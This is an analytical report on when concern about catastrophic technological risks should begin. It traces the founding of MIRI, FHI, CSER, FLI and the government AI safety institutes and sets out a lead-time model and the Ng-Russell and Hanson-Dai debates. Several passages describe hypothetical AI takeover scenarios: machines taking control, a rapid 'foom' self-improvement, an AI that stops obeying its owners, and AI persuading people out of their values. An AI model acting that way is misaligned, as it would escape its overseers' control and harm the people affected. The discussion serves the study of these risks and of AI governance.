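# When to start worrying: the timing of concern about catastrophic technological risks and the case for early risk institutions

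## What it means for concern about a risk to be early, late or premature

In this report, a risk institution is an organisation whose main purpose is to study or reduce a large-scale danger from technology. Some work on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. Several opened years or decades before anyone could observe the danger they were set up to address, and critics have said this was too soon.

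The physicist Leó Szilárd secretly patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, and the first nuclear weapon followed 11 years later, as *New report* (2015) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The outcome of the first case is known, but people still argue about how the second will turn out. MIRI is itself an early risk institute and also one of the main sources on whether early action works, and it warns that nobody had separately vetted the report's conclusions.

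Observers at the time had no good way to tell whether either concern came too soon. Fission, the splitting of the nucleus that makes a bomb possible, was not discovered until late 1938. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Katja Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that he saw no good reason for anyone in 1934 to think Szilárd's idea workable, and that it looks brilliant only because fission was later discovered. He calls Szilárd "half-crank and half-visionary". An observer in 2000 could not have judged the institute's worry any better, because no machine existed whose behaviour could have confirmed or refuted it.

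Concern about a risk can be judged differently in hindsight than on the evidence available at the time. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, separates the two judgments in her study of the 1975 meeting where molecular biologists wrote safety rules for recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms). The feared problems turned out to be close to non-existent, but she finds that scientists still disagree about whether it was reasonable to see a risk given what was known then. The evidence available at the time is the fairer standard for calling concern "premature", because it is all that anyone deciding whether to found an institute has to go on.

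### Three complaints that share a word

People who call a concern premature may mean that the danger is far off, or that nobody can do anything useful about it yet. They may also mean that raising the alarm early does harm, by damaging the credibility of those who raise it, drawing effort away from better uses or producing bad rules. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

The easiest point to concede to a sceptic is that a risk is distant, and someone who concedes it can still think work should start now. The essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* holds that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can figure things out as broadly as humanity does) probably won't come very soon. It still concludes that people should be working now on the cases where AGI takes 20 or 50 years, as well as on the ten-year case.

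The complaint that nothing useful can be done yet can apply to a danger at any distance. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, covered four conversations with researchers who expected the field to solve AI safety "by default". They were more hopeful about solving the problem later, when people would know more about it. Someone could hold that view about a danger five years away, if the work requires seeing the dangerous system first. A self-described outsider made a blunter version of the complaint in a comment on *The AI people have been right a lot*, saying they could not point to any particular breakthrough in 25 years of MIRI's work. This is weak evidence, because an outsider may not know where to look and a poor record wouldn't show that nothing was possible. Early work may also be useful beyond its direct results. Wellerstein thinks Szilárd's 1934 patent achieved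 very little in itself, but he told Grace that five years of thinking about chain reactions left Szilárd better prepared than anyone else to see what fission meant.

A separate charge is that concern about a risk can do harm. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* argues that people who warned about superintelligent AI spread the belief that it was achievable and supremely powerful, and so inspired the creation of OpenAI and other leading laboratories. If that is right, the warnings brought the danger closer, and showing that superintelligent AI is near would not rebut the charge. But this causal claim needs some reason to think that the laboratories would have appeared later, or not at all, without the warnings.

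The harms in the Asilomar case were smaller and are better documented. The scientists' voluntary moratorium delayed promising experiments. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that worry about weapons made with recombinant DNA probably reduced concern about natural bioweapons, which are likely still more effective. But Paul Berg, who led the effort, believed that the scientists' openness won them considerable public trust, so credibility can evidently rise after an alarm even if the danger never appears.

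A false alarm is a warning that leads to action or alarm about a danger that proves absent or much smaller than claimed. This is a different failing from being premature. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) observes that the biologists of the 1970s acted before anyone had even performed a potentially dangerous experiment. But the laboratories were due to perform those experiments next, so the danger, if real, would have been almost immediate. The biologists' concern was therefore not premature, even though they would have learned that it was mistaken if they had waited five years.

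### From the arrival date to the starting date

Lead time is the number of years between the start of work on a danger and the date the danger arrives or is expected. A long lead time isn't the same as an excessive one, because the right date to begin depends on how long the preparation takes. Write $A$ for the arrival date, $P$ for the years of preparation needed and $S$ for the latest safe start:

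$$S = A - P$$

Work on a danger thirty years away can wait twenty years if preparation takes ten, but it is already ten years late if preparation takes forty. Knowing that a danger is decades off is therefore not enough to decide whether work can wait, because the answer also depends on the preparation time, $P$.

The rule works badly when people plug in their best guesses, because it leaves no margin for error. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, a page from a research project on the future of AI, says it is unclear when Szilárd expected nuclear weapons, but quite plausible that he thought they were at least fifteen years away. Fifteen years from 1934 is 1949. If preparing for them took ten years (a figure invented for this example), someone using this date in the rule would have started in 1939 and finished in 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

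Now suppose both numbers are uncertain. The danger is equally likely to arrive in 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 years, and preparation is equally likely to take 5, 10 or 15. The averages are 30 and 10, so under the simple rule preparation starts in year 20. But starting then finishes in time in only 53% of the fifteen possible combinations. Starting in year 10 raises that to 73%, and starting today raises it to 93%. A planner who wants a 90% chance of being ready therefore has to start now, even though the expected date of the danger is 30 years away.

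The same point has a general form. If $A$ and $P$ are independent and roughly bell-shaped, with means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_P$ and standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_P$, then the latest start that gives a probability $q$ of finishing in time is

$$S_q = (\mu_A - \mu_P) - z_q\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_P^2}$$

where $z_q$ is about 1.28 for 90% and 1.64 for 95%. With means of 30 and 10 years and standard deviations of 12 and 5, the square root is 13. The 90% start falls about three years from now, and the 95% start fell more than a year ago. Uncertainty moves the starting date forward, and it does so whichever of the two quantities is the uncertain one.

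People tend to argue about $\sigma_A$ and forget $\sigma_P$. In late 1942 Vannevar Bush, the administrator who pushed the American bomb programme into production, estimated that bomb production would start around the turn of 1945 and cost $400 million. The bombs came in July 1945 and cost $2 billion. Wellerstein calls the nearly correct date something of a coincidence. Bush underestimated the cost by a factor of five even though he was looking less than three years ahead, at a project he was driving himself.

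This doesn't prove that starting earlier is always better. Suppose that useful work cannot begin until some enabling discovery, at date $D$. Preparation then finishes at $\max(S, D) + P$, so opening an institute before $D$ doesn't make preparation finish any sooner. If $D$ is fifteen years away in the example above, the chance of being ready drops from 93% to 67%, however early the founders start. This is what the complaint that "nothing useful can be done yet" means, and whether it is true depends on the kind of work. The other remaining complaint is that early alarm does harm. That harm grows with every year of early alarm and has to be subtracted from the benefit. A planner also has to multiply the benefit by the probability that the danger is real. Grace notes that this probability needn't be above a half, because a large catastrophe can justify precautions even when it is unlikely.

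### The institutions and their dates

Sundaram traces the study of existential risk to working scientists, and names the Pugwash conferences and the Doomsday Clock as key moments. The clock belongs to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the oldest entry below.

| Founded | Institution | Main concern | Timing against the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* | Nuclear weapons | Months after Hiroshima |
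| 1957 | Pugwash Conferences | Nuclear war | Twelve years after Hiroshima |
| 1962 | Council for a Livable World | Nuclear weapons | Seventeen years after Hiroshima |
| 1986 | Foresight Institute | Nanotechnology | Before the machines it foresaw |
| 2000 | Singularity Institute (later MIRI) | AI beyond human ability | Before any such AI |
| 2005 | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford (closed 2024) | Humanity's long-term prospects | Mixed: some dangers present, some foreseen |
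| 2012 | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | Existential risks generally | Mixed, as at Oxford |
| 2014 | Future of Life Institute | Large-scale technological risk, above all AI | Before the AI it chiefly feared |
| From 2023 | Government AI safety institutes, first in the UK and US | Advanced AI models | After capable chatbots were in public use |

The nuclear bodies all came after the weapon. Szilárd had the idea early, but he founded the Council for a Livable World only in 1962, 28 years after his patent, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Living Legacy of Council Founder Leo Szilard* (2015). From 1986 the order reversed, and private founders and universities set up organisations for dangers that were still forecasts. More private AI safety organisations followed, including the Alignment Research Center, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline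 of AI safety* lists under 2021. Governments joined later, only when there were systems to test.

A founding date is a rough guide to when work on a danger began. The Foresight Institute set out to promote nanotechnology as well as to think about its risks. The Singularity Institute started with the aim of speeding up AI, and by about 2005 its main work was managing the risks. But it was already considering safety before then. In an early notice, Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky lists "Friendly AI (goal architectures for benevolence)" among the subjects under analysis. The choice of starting year changes the Singularity Institute's lead time by up to five years.

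### Six features that lower the odds

Even if the dates favour an early start, the effort may still be the kind that fails. MIRI asked Alexander Berger about this when he worked at the charity evaluator GiveWell and was doubtful about AI safety work. Grace used the conversation to list six features that made such preparation look unpromising to him.

Novelty means that the predicted event is relatively unlike earlier problems. Familiar dangers have known remedies. Grace remarks that even a new disease probably still calls for gloves, quarantine and hospitals. She also mentions AI outcomes such as total unemployment and government by non-humans. Nobody has policies ready for these two outcomes, and there are no past cases from which to estimate how likely they are.

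Low scientific concern means that highly credentialed scientists aren't very worried about a risk. Their lack of worry is some evidence that there's nothing to worry about. But if they're wrong, the effort to reduce the risk lacks the people with the skill to do the work and the standing to get others to follow. Grace found in 2015 that AI researchers rarely led the action on AI risk, whereas leading molecular biologists ran the Asilomar conference.

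A complex prediction, in Berger's comparison, is more complicated than the basic physical dynamics of climate change. Each added step is another chance to be wrong. If five independent steps each have an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only about a third. Complex predictions also tend to cross disciplines, so no one is an expert on every step.

Responses to a risk also differ in specificity, the extent to which they help only with the predicted problem. Broadly useful work gets done more often and keeps its value if the danger never comes. Asilomar produced a moratorium, which was worth having only if recombinant DNA was dangerous, and physical containment rules, which improved laboratory safety regardless. In AI, Grace classes basic research on decision theory as broadly useful and specific containment strategies as specific to the predicted problem.

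A problem offers little feedback when people get only one attempt at it, instead of repeated attempts with frequent news of success or failure. People get better at problems when failing does little harm. Some one-off dangers still allow indirect feedback, and Grace's example is a sudden halt to the ocean current that warms Europe. If carbon dioxide levels are closely tied to the chance of a halt, planners can watch those levels to learn whether their policies work, even if the current never slows. Without a measure like that, a research group can spend ten years going the wrong way without finding out.

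Early action, finally, means starting fifteen years or more before the predicted event. Forecasts are less accurate further into the future, and the technology may arrive in a form that the early workers didn't plan for (the reaction in Szilárd's patent wasn't fission). Donors and staff also have to keep going that long without evidence that they were right. Starting early makes the shortage of feedback worse, because mistakes can go uncorrected for longer.

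Only this last feature concerns how far off the danger is. Most of the others affect whether early work can accomplish anything, and specificity affects how much of the effort is wasted if the danger doesn't materialise. Berger's doubts were therefore mostly not about AI timelines, and a forecast of earlier arrival would leave many of them unresolved.

The argument from the list to pessimism is that very few successful efforts seem to have had all six features. AI Impacts noticed a gap in this argument. Successes could be rare because such efforts usually fail or because hardly anyone has tried, and these explanations lead to very different conclusions. If the true success rate were 30%, three attempts would all fail about a third of the time, so three failures would be only weak evidence for pessimism, while three hundred would be very strong evidence. The project's own search found four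 examples that fit the description reasonably well: three actions Szilárd took concerning nuclear weapons and a novel by H. G. Wells.

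## How the first existential risk institutes argued for their own founding

The first existential risk institutes opened between 2000 and 2014, before Grace and her colleagues looked for past cases of successful early action, so the institutes' founders had to argue on other grounds. The earliest of them argued for building advanced AI as fast as possible.

### A race against nanotechnology

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky posted a plan to several mailing lists, proposing a nonprofit to bring about the "Singularity", by which he meant creating an intelligence greater than any human's. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) called nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules) the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He expected that a mind far more capable than ours could prevent such a catastrophe, so he thought the way to survive was to finish the AI before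 anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology.

His method was a "seed AI", a program that begins less intelligent than a human and repeatedly redesigns itself until it is more intelligent. He set 2010 as the target and preferred 2005, but explained that these were deadlines for winning the race, not the most likely dates. The institute would start with one or two full-time developers, grow to a couple of dozen people once it had a major sponsor, and rely in the long run on funding from Silicon Valley millionaires. He also wanted supporters to be ready to oppose or evade AI regulation.

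This argument about timing is unusually complete. It has a danger, a deadline and a programme of work, so a reader could tell from it when to start. None of the later founders was so definite. But Yudkowsky's institute later came to see his remedy as the main danger.

The Singularity Institute kept its first aim for some time. In the notice about its charity status that the Foresight Institute published, Yudkowsky said the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity". As late as April 2004, the blogger Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* copied the phrase "devoted solely to creating the Singularity" from its website. MIRI (2024) explains that the founders were originally in a hurry because they assumed that greater-than-human intelligence would bring greater-than-human morality, which would have left no separate safety problem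 to solve.

The institute's early documents don't quite fit this explanation. According to Timelines Wiki, its tax filings for 2000 to 2006 gave its mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out design features meant to make an AI benevolent, which would be unnecessary if intelligence alone ensured benevolence.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, on the site Read the Sequences, probably resolves this. He recalls that by 2001 he had noticed the problem of making AI friendly but didn't really believe he could fail at it. In late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and saw that, to the extent they were coherent at all, they would have been lethal. He had also argued against delay on the familiar grounds that careless projects would finish first if careful ones slowed down. He now thought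 this argument had made him focus on his rivals and overlook the chance that his own project would kill everyone. He concluded that he had to stop and say he wasn't ready to write code.

MIRI dates its turn to alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that match human values, to about 2003, but its official mission changed more slowly. In 2007 the mission became developing "safe, stable and self-modifying" artificial general intelligence, and in 2010 the institute added improving the odds of "humanity surviving future technological advances". The Singularity Institute's 2011 strategic plan included estimating current levels of AI risk. In 2013 the stated purpose finally became making sure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and the institute would build such an intelligence only "as necessary".

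### A three-year project at Oxford

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 with a very different pitch. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, he had heard that the philanthropist James Martin planned to fund research on the future at Oxford, so he took his case to the university's development office. A story told at the institute also has Bostrom sitting next to Martin at a donors' dinner, but the details are hazy. Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid for FHI.

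In October 2005, the founders of the Future of Humanity Institute wrote on its first website that they hoped it would become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". The statement, reprinted in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), does not mention extinction or AI. The institute's first major project was on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a central subject only around 2010, after Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk and found that its chapter on AI kept growing.

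The case for FHI was mainly that large questions about the future mattered and that universities had no place for them. Sandberg writes that academic funders like research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and FHI began with none of these. In April 2006 Bostrom called its agenda "opportunistic", meaning that researchers would take up questions that they could analyse and on which new insight would help humanity most. A founder who argues this way doesn't need to know when any particular danger will arrive, or even which danger matters most, because the staff can change subject as they learn.

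Martin thought of the present century as a "make or break century". Yet the university initially set the institute up for only three years, and in its early years it had just three salaried researchers besides the director. They took on less relevant projects to cover costs, and felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise. Direct funding from Martin's school ended in 2012, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*, and other donors took over.

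### Cambridge announces a centre

The Cambridge institute began with a taxi ride in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011, which the philosopher Huw Price shared with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Tallinn told him that he thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) recalls that he already knew the idea but had never met anyone who took it so seriously, let alone someone with such a solid career in software.

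Price was moving to Cambridge to become Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy. He already knew Martin Rees, a Cambridge cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society who worried mostly about biotechnology. Whitehead reports in *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind* that Rees, in a 2003 book, had put the chance of civilisation ending this century as high as 50:50. Price thought he might be able to bring Rees, Tallinn and their circles together, and took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity College.

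In November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced that the three proposed to found a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). They had no physical centre and no long-term funding. Price argued for the centre in the announcement and at more length in his essay. He wrote that humans dominate the planet because of their intelligence, which is the product of biological accidents and tight limits, such as a skull that has to fit through a birth canal. He thought technology would probably offer a way round these limits, either by altering human minds or by building machines with comparable abilities. Humans might then be to machines what gorillas are now to humans. Gorillas are dying out, he said, because humans control their environment, not because humans are actively hostile to them.

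Price asked those who doubted that machines could get so far how high up the ladder of animal intelligence they thought AI could climb. Whether they stopped at fish or at early mammals, he challenged them to name what biology did next that no machine could do. He was more cautious about the danger. He had seen no strong case for being as gloomy as Tallinn was in the taxi, but he saw "no compelling grounds for confidence" that humans would come through the change in reasonable shape, and he thought this was enough to justify concern. A sceptic can fairly object that people lack compelling grounds for confidence about many imagined dangers, but the objection is weaker against Price because he asked only for "a little of our intellectual resources".

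Price admitted that the subject could sound like science fiction. He also argued openly, as the other founders hadn't, that if there were significant risks, it would be "an additional danger" for them to stay outside serious investigation for sociological reasons. He said Cambridge could give these questions "the prominence and academic respectability that they deserve". The founders acted on this by recruiting eminent advisers. Whitehead counts 26 scientists, including Stephen Hawking, the economist Partha Dasgupta and the geneticist George Church.

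The centre was slow to follow the announcement. Price approached FHI about raising money together, and in January 2013 they applied to the European Research Council for a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk", with Price, Rees, Bostrom and Dasgupta as lead investigators. Nine months after the announcement, the application had passed two rounds, but the final decision was still months away. In the meantime, a Cambridge humanities research centre agreed to house CSER, and an FHI staff member became its part-time acting manager. Tallinn personally paid for this, as well as for lectures, workshops and the writing of more grant applications.

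The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a later case study of the centre's influence, lists the people who did the underlying research and when the university hired them. Apart from professors who were already there, the first arrived in April 2015 and the next in September 2015, 29 and 34 months after the announcement. Others may have started sooner, since the list covers only one case study. Still, founding an institute evidently takes time, so any estimate of the latest safe start should add perhaps two or three years to the preparation time $P$ to allow for this.

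### A launch at MIT

Tallinn was also one of five founding members of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which held its launch event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 May 2014. FLI's mission, as quoted in CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014), was to "catalyze and support research and initiatives for safeguarding life" and to develop "optimistic visions of the future". The founders didn't claim in this mission statement that any danger was close or that scholars had neglected it.

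The Future of Life Institute (FLI) relied on well-known people much as Price had relied on Cambridge. The actor Alan Alda chaired its launch panel, whose members included Church and the physicist Frank Wilczek, whom the Future of Life Institute (2014) introduced as a Nobel laureate. FLI organised and funded other people's work. Within eight months of the launch it had brought AI builders together with economists, lawyers and ethicists in Puerto Rico, and it began making research grants the same year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Our history*.

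### Would the same arguments have worked in 1965?

This worry dates back at least to 1951, when Alan Turing said in a lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 his former colleague, the mathematician I. J. Good, wrote that an "ultraintelligent" machine would design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". He said it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good expected such a machine in the near future and thought human survival depended on building it, which is close to what Yudkowsky believed in 2000. The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) wrote that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and asked whether people could guide events so as to survive.

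Someone could have cited Good's 1965 paper as grounds for founding an institute. If an argument made in 2012 would have applied equally well in 1965, it can't explain why 2012 was the right time.

Consider high stakes at low probability, which did most of the work at Cambridge. Tallinn compared preparing for such risks to wearing a seat belt, which makes sense even when an accident is unlikely. Write $p$ for the probability that the danger is real, $r$ for the fraction of it that an institute would remove, and $L$ for the number of lives at stake. The expected number of lives saved is then

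$$p \times r \times L$$

Suppose $p$ is 1% and $r$ is one in a million (both figures are invented). With about 7.1 billion people alive in 2012, the institute saves 71 lives in expectation. With 3.3 billion alive in 1965, it saves 33. Either figure might justify a small research group, and both become vast if future generations count too. The founding date matters mostly through its effect on $r$, because an institute may achieve more at one time than at another. None of the founders tried to estimate that difference. The seat belt comparison makes it easy to miss, because seat belts already exist and people know roughly what they do, whereas an institute in 1965 would have had to invent protections against technologies that nobody had built.

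Academic neglect was the main argument for FHI and a large part of the one for CSER. This argument was strongest in 1965, when no institute worked on the problem; by the time FLI opened there were three. An argument from neglect therefore always favours founding an institute as early as possible. It also doesn't explain why scholars stayed away. Price blamed sociology, but some may have considered the idea and judged it weak. He mentions a Cambridge zoologist who feared designer bacteria and found the AI risk rather far-fetched, though the zoologist admitted to being no expert. Such disagreement supports a centre with a broad remit, like CSER, better than one devoted to AI.

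Historical precedent played a smaller part, and mostly at Cambridge. Price pointed out that his chair was named after Bertrand Russell, who spent his last years trying to protect humanity from nuclear war. According to the University of Cambridge's *A Fair Go*, Price admires Russell most for his work on disarmament. This precedent was available in 1965 too. Russell had even warned of dangers beyond nuclear weapons by then. Sundaram quotes his letter to Einstein, who died in 1955, warning that the H-bomb "does not exhaust the destructive possibilities of science". But Russell campaigned against weapons that existed, so although his example shows that scholars can organise against a technological danger, it gives little guidance on whether to do so decades before the technology appears.

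Cambridge was just as respectable in 1965, so Good could have appealed to its reputation as Price did. Good was a Cambridge-trained mathematician who had worked as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park, but his standing alone didn't create a field. Perhaps that took an institution, as Price's argument implies, or perhaps it took colleagues with something to work on. A famous university can also make a mistaken worry respectable, so Price's argument only helps if there is some other reason to think the subject deserves attention.

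The founders could have used the length of preparation to work out when to begin, but the academic ones hardly did. Price placed the decisive moment "this century or next", a range that in 2012 covered 188 years. Subtracting any plausible preparation time from that range gives a latest safe start that could be long past or more than a century away. Vinge's forecast is more useful. If the deadline was 2023 and preparation takes twenty years (again an invented figure), work had to begin by 2003. Good expected the machine soon, so on his view an institute would have been urgent in 1965, but his forecast was wrong by decades.

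The Cambridge announcement contained one piece of evidence that Good lacked, the growth in computing power since 1965. Gordon Moore proposed his law about that growth in 1965, when it was only a forecast. At one doubling every two years, there had been about 23 doublings by 2012, an increase of more than eight million times. Price and Tallinn thought it irresponsible to assume that the curve would never reach the complexity of a human brain. This gives some reason to prefer 2012 to 1965 as the time to start worrying, but the reason would be much stronger if they had estimated how far along the curve the brain lies.

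An institute in 1965 might still have found useful work. Yudkowsky didn't need to see a dangerous machine to change his mind in 2002. He worked out by reflection that great intelligence doesn't guarantee good values, and in principle a philosopher could have done the same in 1965. Price's main argument also doesn't depend on any discovery made after Good's paper. However, Yudkowsky credits his change of mind to an insight into optimisation, and it is hard to know how much that insight owed to the computer science done since 1965. Even if a 1965 institute had reached the same conclusion, it might have had nothing to test it on for forty years.

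### Governments wait for something to test

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their case rested on capable AI models that millions of people were already using, rather than on what machines might do in this century or the next. The British government made evaluating advanced AI systems its institute's first task.

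Seeing the models seems to have persuaded officials after two decades of argument had not. MIRI reports that after ChatGPT appeared, policymakers and the public were more receptive to arguments about extinction than its staff had expected. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That year the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened a US Senate forum by asking those present for their probability of a doomsday scenario. MIRI also attributes some of the change to public warnings from the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

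An argument based on testing does settle when to found an institute, because nobody could have made it in 1965 or 2012. Testing also gives the staff regular feedback, and if models keep passing well-designed tests, ministers have a reason to spend less. No event in 2012 could have counted against Price's argument in this way. But a government that waits for models it can test can prepare only in the years between the first capable models and the first dangerous ones. Passing a test today is also weak evidence about a much more capable model.

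## The case that concern came too soon

The governments that founded AI safety institutes in 2023 waited until they had models to test, roughly as critics of the earlier institutes had recommended. The best-known objection came from Andrew Ng, a Stanford machine learning researcher, while he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu.

### Overpopulation on Mars

In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, Ng compared worrying about an evil superintelligence with worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has landed there. A forum post, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"), includes a longer press quotation in which Ng says that some AI might turn evil "hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands of years from now", and that this is too far away for him to know how to work on it productively.

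Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who founded a research centre on keeping AI under human control, replied in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He said that the right time to worry depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives, which is the rule $S = A - P$ in words. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. People would start an emergency project at once, because nobody can say in advance how long it would take to learn to stop it.

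Russell also thought the Mars comparison was false, because people are already putting huge resources into making AI more capable, while hardly anyone is trying to move billions of people to Mars. He suggested comparing AI research instead to a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat there.

The asteroid example makes Russell's argument too easy. Astronomers would know the date of the impact and engineers would know what kind of object they had to deflect, but Ng denied that anyone had this sort of knowledge about dangerous AI. And if the danger is 300 years away, Russell's rule justifies starting now only if preparation takes 300 years. His reply is therefore strong against someone who expects the danger in fifty years and wants to wait, but it defeats Ng only if Ng's date is uncertain.

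Ng wrote that almost all the economic value of deep learning came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled, and that the supply of labelled data limited this kind of learning. He hoped for a breakthrough in learning from unlabelled data, but said that nobody could predict when it would come. If so, he couldn't be confident that it was centuries away. The language models behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released less than ten years after Ng's remarks, learn mostly from unlabelled text. This advance doesn't show that AI will threaten humanity, but it removed one of the limits Ng had pointed to when he said he saw no realistic path to such a threat.

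A commenter on the forum post similarly said that MIRI was arguing that people who are unsure when AI will arrive shouldn't be confident they have enough time, without claiming to know that it would arrive soon.

Some sceptics went further than Ng. Russell quotes a report from AI100, a long-running study of AI, which says that a race of superhuman robots is probably not even possible. He complains that the report offers no argument for this, and asks what evidence could show that no physical arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. Dafoe, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, cites nuclear physics, where detailed designs for reactors and weapons followed within a few years of the key idea. He concludes that it is better to anticipate human ingenuity than to underestimate it. One fast case is weak support for this, and fusion power, which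 physicists have pursued since the 1950s, suggests the opposite. But the nuclear case does show that experts can be very wrong about how far off a technology is.

### Hanson's case for waiting

Ng said only that he didn't know how to do useful work on the problem yet. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gives a fuller argument for why nobody should expect to know this early. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from 2019, he agrees that AI will be a big part of the world when it arrives and will deserve a fair amount of effort at some point. But he would hold back until then, because people will know more later and resources saved now can grow. A donor who invests $1 million at 5% a year would have about $4.3 million after thirty years to spend on researchers who understand the problem better.

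Hanson asked his interviewers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of solving nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police. He thinks it makes sense to build up a field only shortly before anyone needs it. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him making the same point about the year 1500 and recommending saving the resources or using them to improve control of today's organisations.

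The comparison assumes much of what it needs to show. A scholar in the year 1000 had no physics to start from, whereas Yudkowsky in 2000 had computers, probability theory and programs that learned from data. Hanson's test is whether the time it takes to build a field roughly matches the time until people need it, so the answer depends on how far away AI was. He thought it was at least a century away and perhaps several. Bergal (2019), in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, notes that AI researchers estimated about 50 years, and she suspects that this difference explains much of his disagreement with people who worry about AI risk.

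Hanson (2022), in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, gives another reason for thinking that early work would be wasted. He imagines an AI that schedules cars for a taxi firm. If it stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI running a whole company or an army could do more damage before anyone cut off its supplies. But owners and governments have long dealt with managers and generals who stop obeying them, and Hanson thinks competition, law and liability insurance mostly limit the harm. He writes that controlling a system has usually depended on knowing its details, so he sees little value in designing controls before those details exist.

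Hanson allows one exception, which people in this debate call "foom". As Hanson (2017) describes it in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, a small team finds a big improvement to its AI, which then helps the team find more. Within hours to months the AI is more powerful than the rest of the world put together. No law or competitor could restrain it, so safety would depend on the design it started from. Hanson agrees that foom could justify early work if it might come soon, but he thinks it unlikely.

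Hanson's reason is that innovation isn't very "lumpy", meaning that it rarely comes in a few large jumps. If human-level AI will arrive in a single jump, after an average wait of 200 years, the chance that it arrives next year is 1 in 200, which Hanson says is high enough to do something about. If it instead needs thousands of small advances, the wait will be close to the average, perhaps 10% shorter or longer, and the chance that it arrives next year is practically nil. As evidence that innovation isn't lumpy, he cites the best locomotives since about 1800, which improved fairly smoothly, and academic papers, where the few most cited account for only a small share of all citations.

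This is decent evidence against a sudden jump, although citations measure how much attention papers get, not what machines can do. It is much weaker evidence that AI is far off, because steady progress can also be fast, which would give people some warning but not much time.

### The argument over whether money can replace time

Hanson had written that foom was still the main reason for society to be concerned about AI risk now. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety, replied in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* with reasons for urgency that don't depend on foom. He argued that giving an AI human values probably makes it more expensive to design and run, so if the first human-level AIs lack such values, safer ones may never catch up commercially. AIs may also take over the economy at a pace slow for them but quick for humans, and human property rights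 may not survive a large gap in ability. A very capable AI could also talk people out of their values before anyone had built an equally capable one to protect them.

Hanson answered in the comments that solving problems is mostly a matter of "total resources devoted, not time devoted", so society loses little by waiting if it gets a clear sign of trouble and can then move a lot of money and people to the problem. Dai replied that the safest approaches seem to require answers to hard philosophical problems, which might take a century even if work started immediately, so starting after a ten-year warning would be pretty hopeless. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much, and wrote that people can do plenty of useful work on concrete variations once they see "the actual form of relevant systems".

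Dai also pointed out that a donor can invest money for later, but a researcher who stays idle today doesn't add to the number of researchers in the future. He expected plenty of money to arrive once the warnings were clear, but thought there would still be a shortage of people able to use it.

Other readers disputed Hanson's claim about total resources. One compared the problem to inventing general relativity, where fifty mediocre physicists couldn't replace Einstein and fifty Einsteins wouldn't have finished fifty times as fast. Another guessed, from experience of software projects, that output equals time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. If $Q$ is output, $T$ is years and $N$ is people, then

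$$Q = T \log N$$

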